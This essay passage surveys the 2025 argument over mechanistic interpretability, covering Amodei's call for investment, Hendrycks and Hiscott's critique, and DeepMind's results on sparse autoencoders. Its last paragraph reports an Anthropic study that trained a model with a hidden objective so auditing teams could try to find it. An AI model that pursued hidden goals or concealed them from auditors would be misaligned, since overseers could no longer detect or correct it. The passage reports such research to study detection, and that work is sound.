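In 2025 AI safety researchers argued about how much effort to put into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior by working out what its internal parts do. In April, Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged other laboratories to invest more in it in his essay "The Urgency of Interpretability". In May, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability" that years of work had produced little practical insight, and that researchers should study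 broader patterns of activity across a network instead of its smallest parts.

Several tactics from earlier disputes reappeared. Hendrycks and Hiscott's demand for practical results resembles the earlier demand for working code, and it is a fair demand to make of a field that promises a tool for finding dangerous models. Each side also recommended its own work. Anthropic has a large interpretability team and hoped to gain commercially from the research, while Hendrycks had helped to develop the approach he wanted to see more of. Moral accusation played little part here, but it was prominent again in the 2026 statement against Anthropic.

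The most persuasive evidence came from people who had reason to hope for a different result. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features people may be able to recognise. In March 2025 the team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and that it was giving them a lower priority. The result concerns only one tool, and in December 2025 Leo Gao of OpenAI was still defending the goal of fully understanding neural networks.

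Amodei did offer a dated target, which neither camp's theorists had done for friendliness in 2011. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He did not say what the company would do if it missed. Anthropic had already tried a version of the right test. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but they could also search the training data, so their success does not show how much interpretability contributed. Repeating the test with only interpretability tools would be more informative, and a donor could understand the result without knowing how the tools work.
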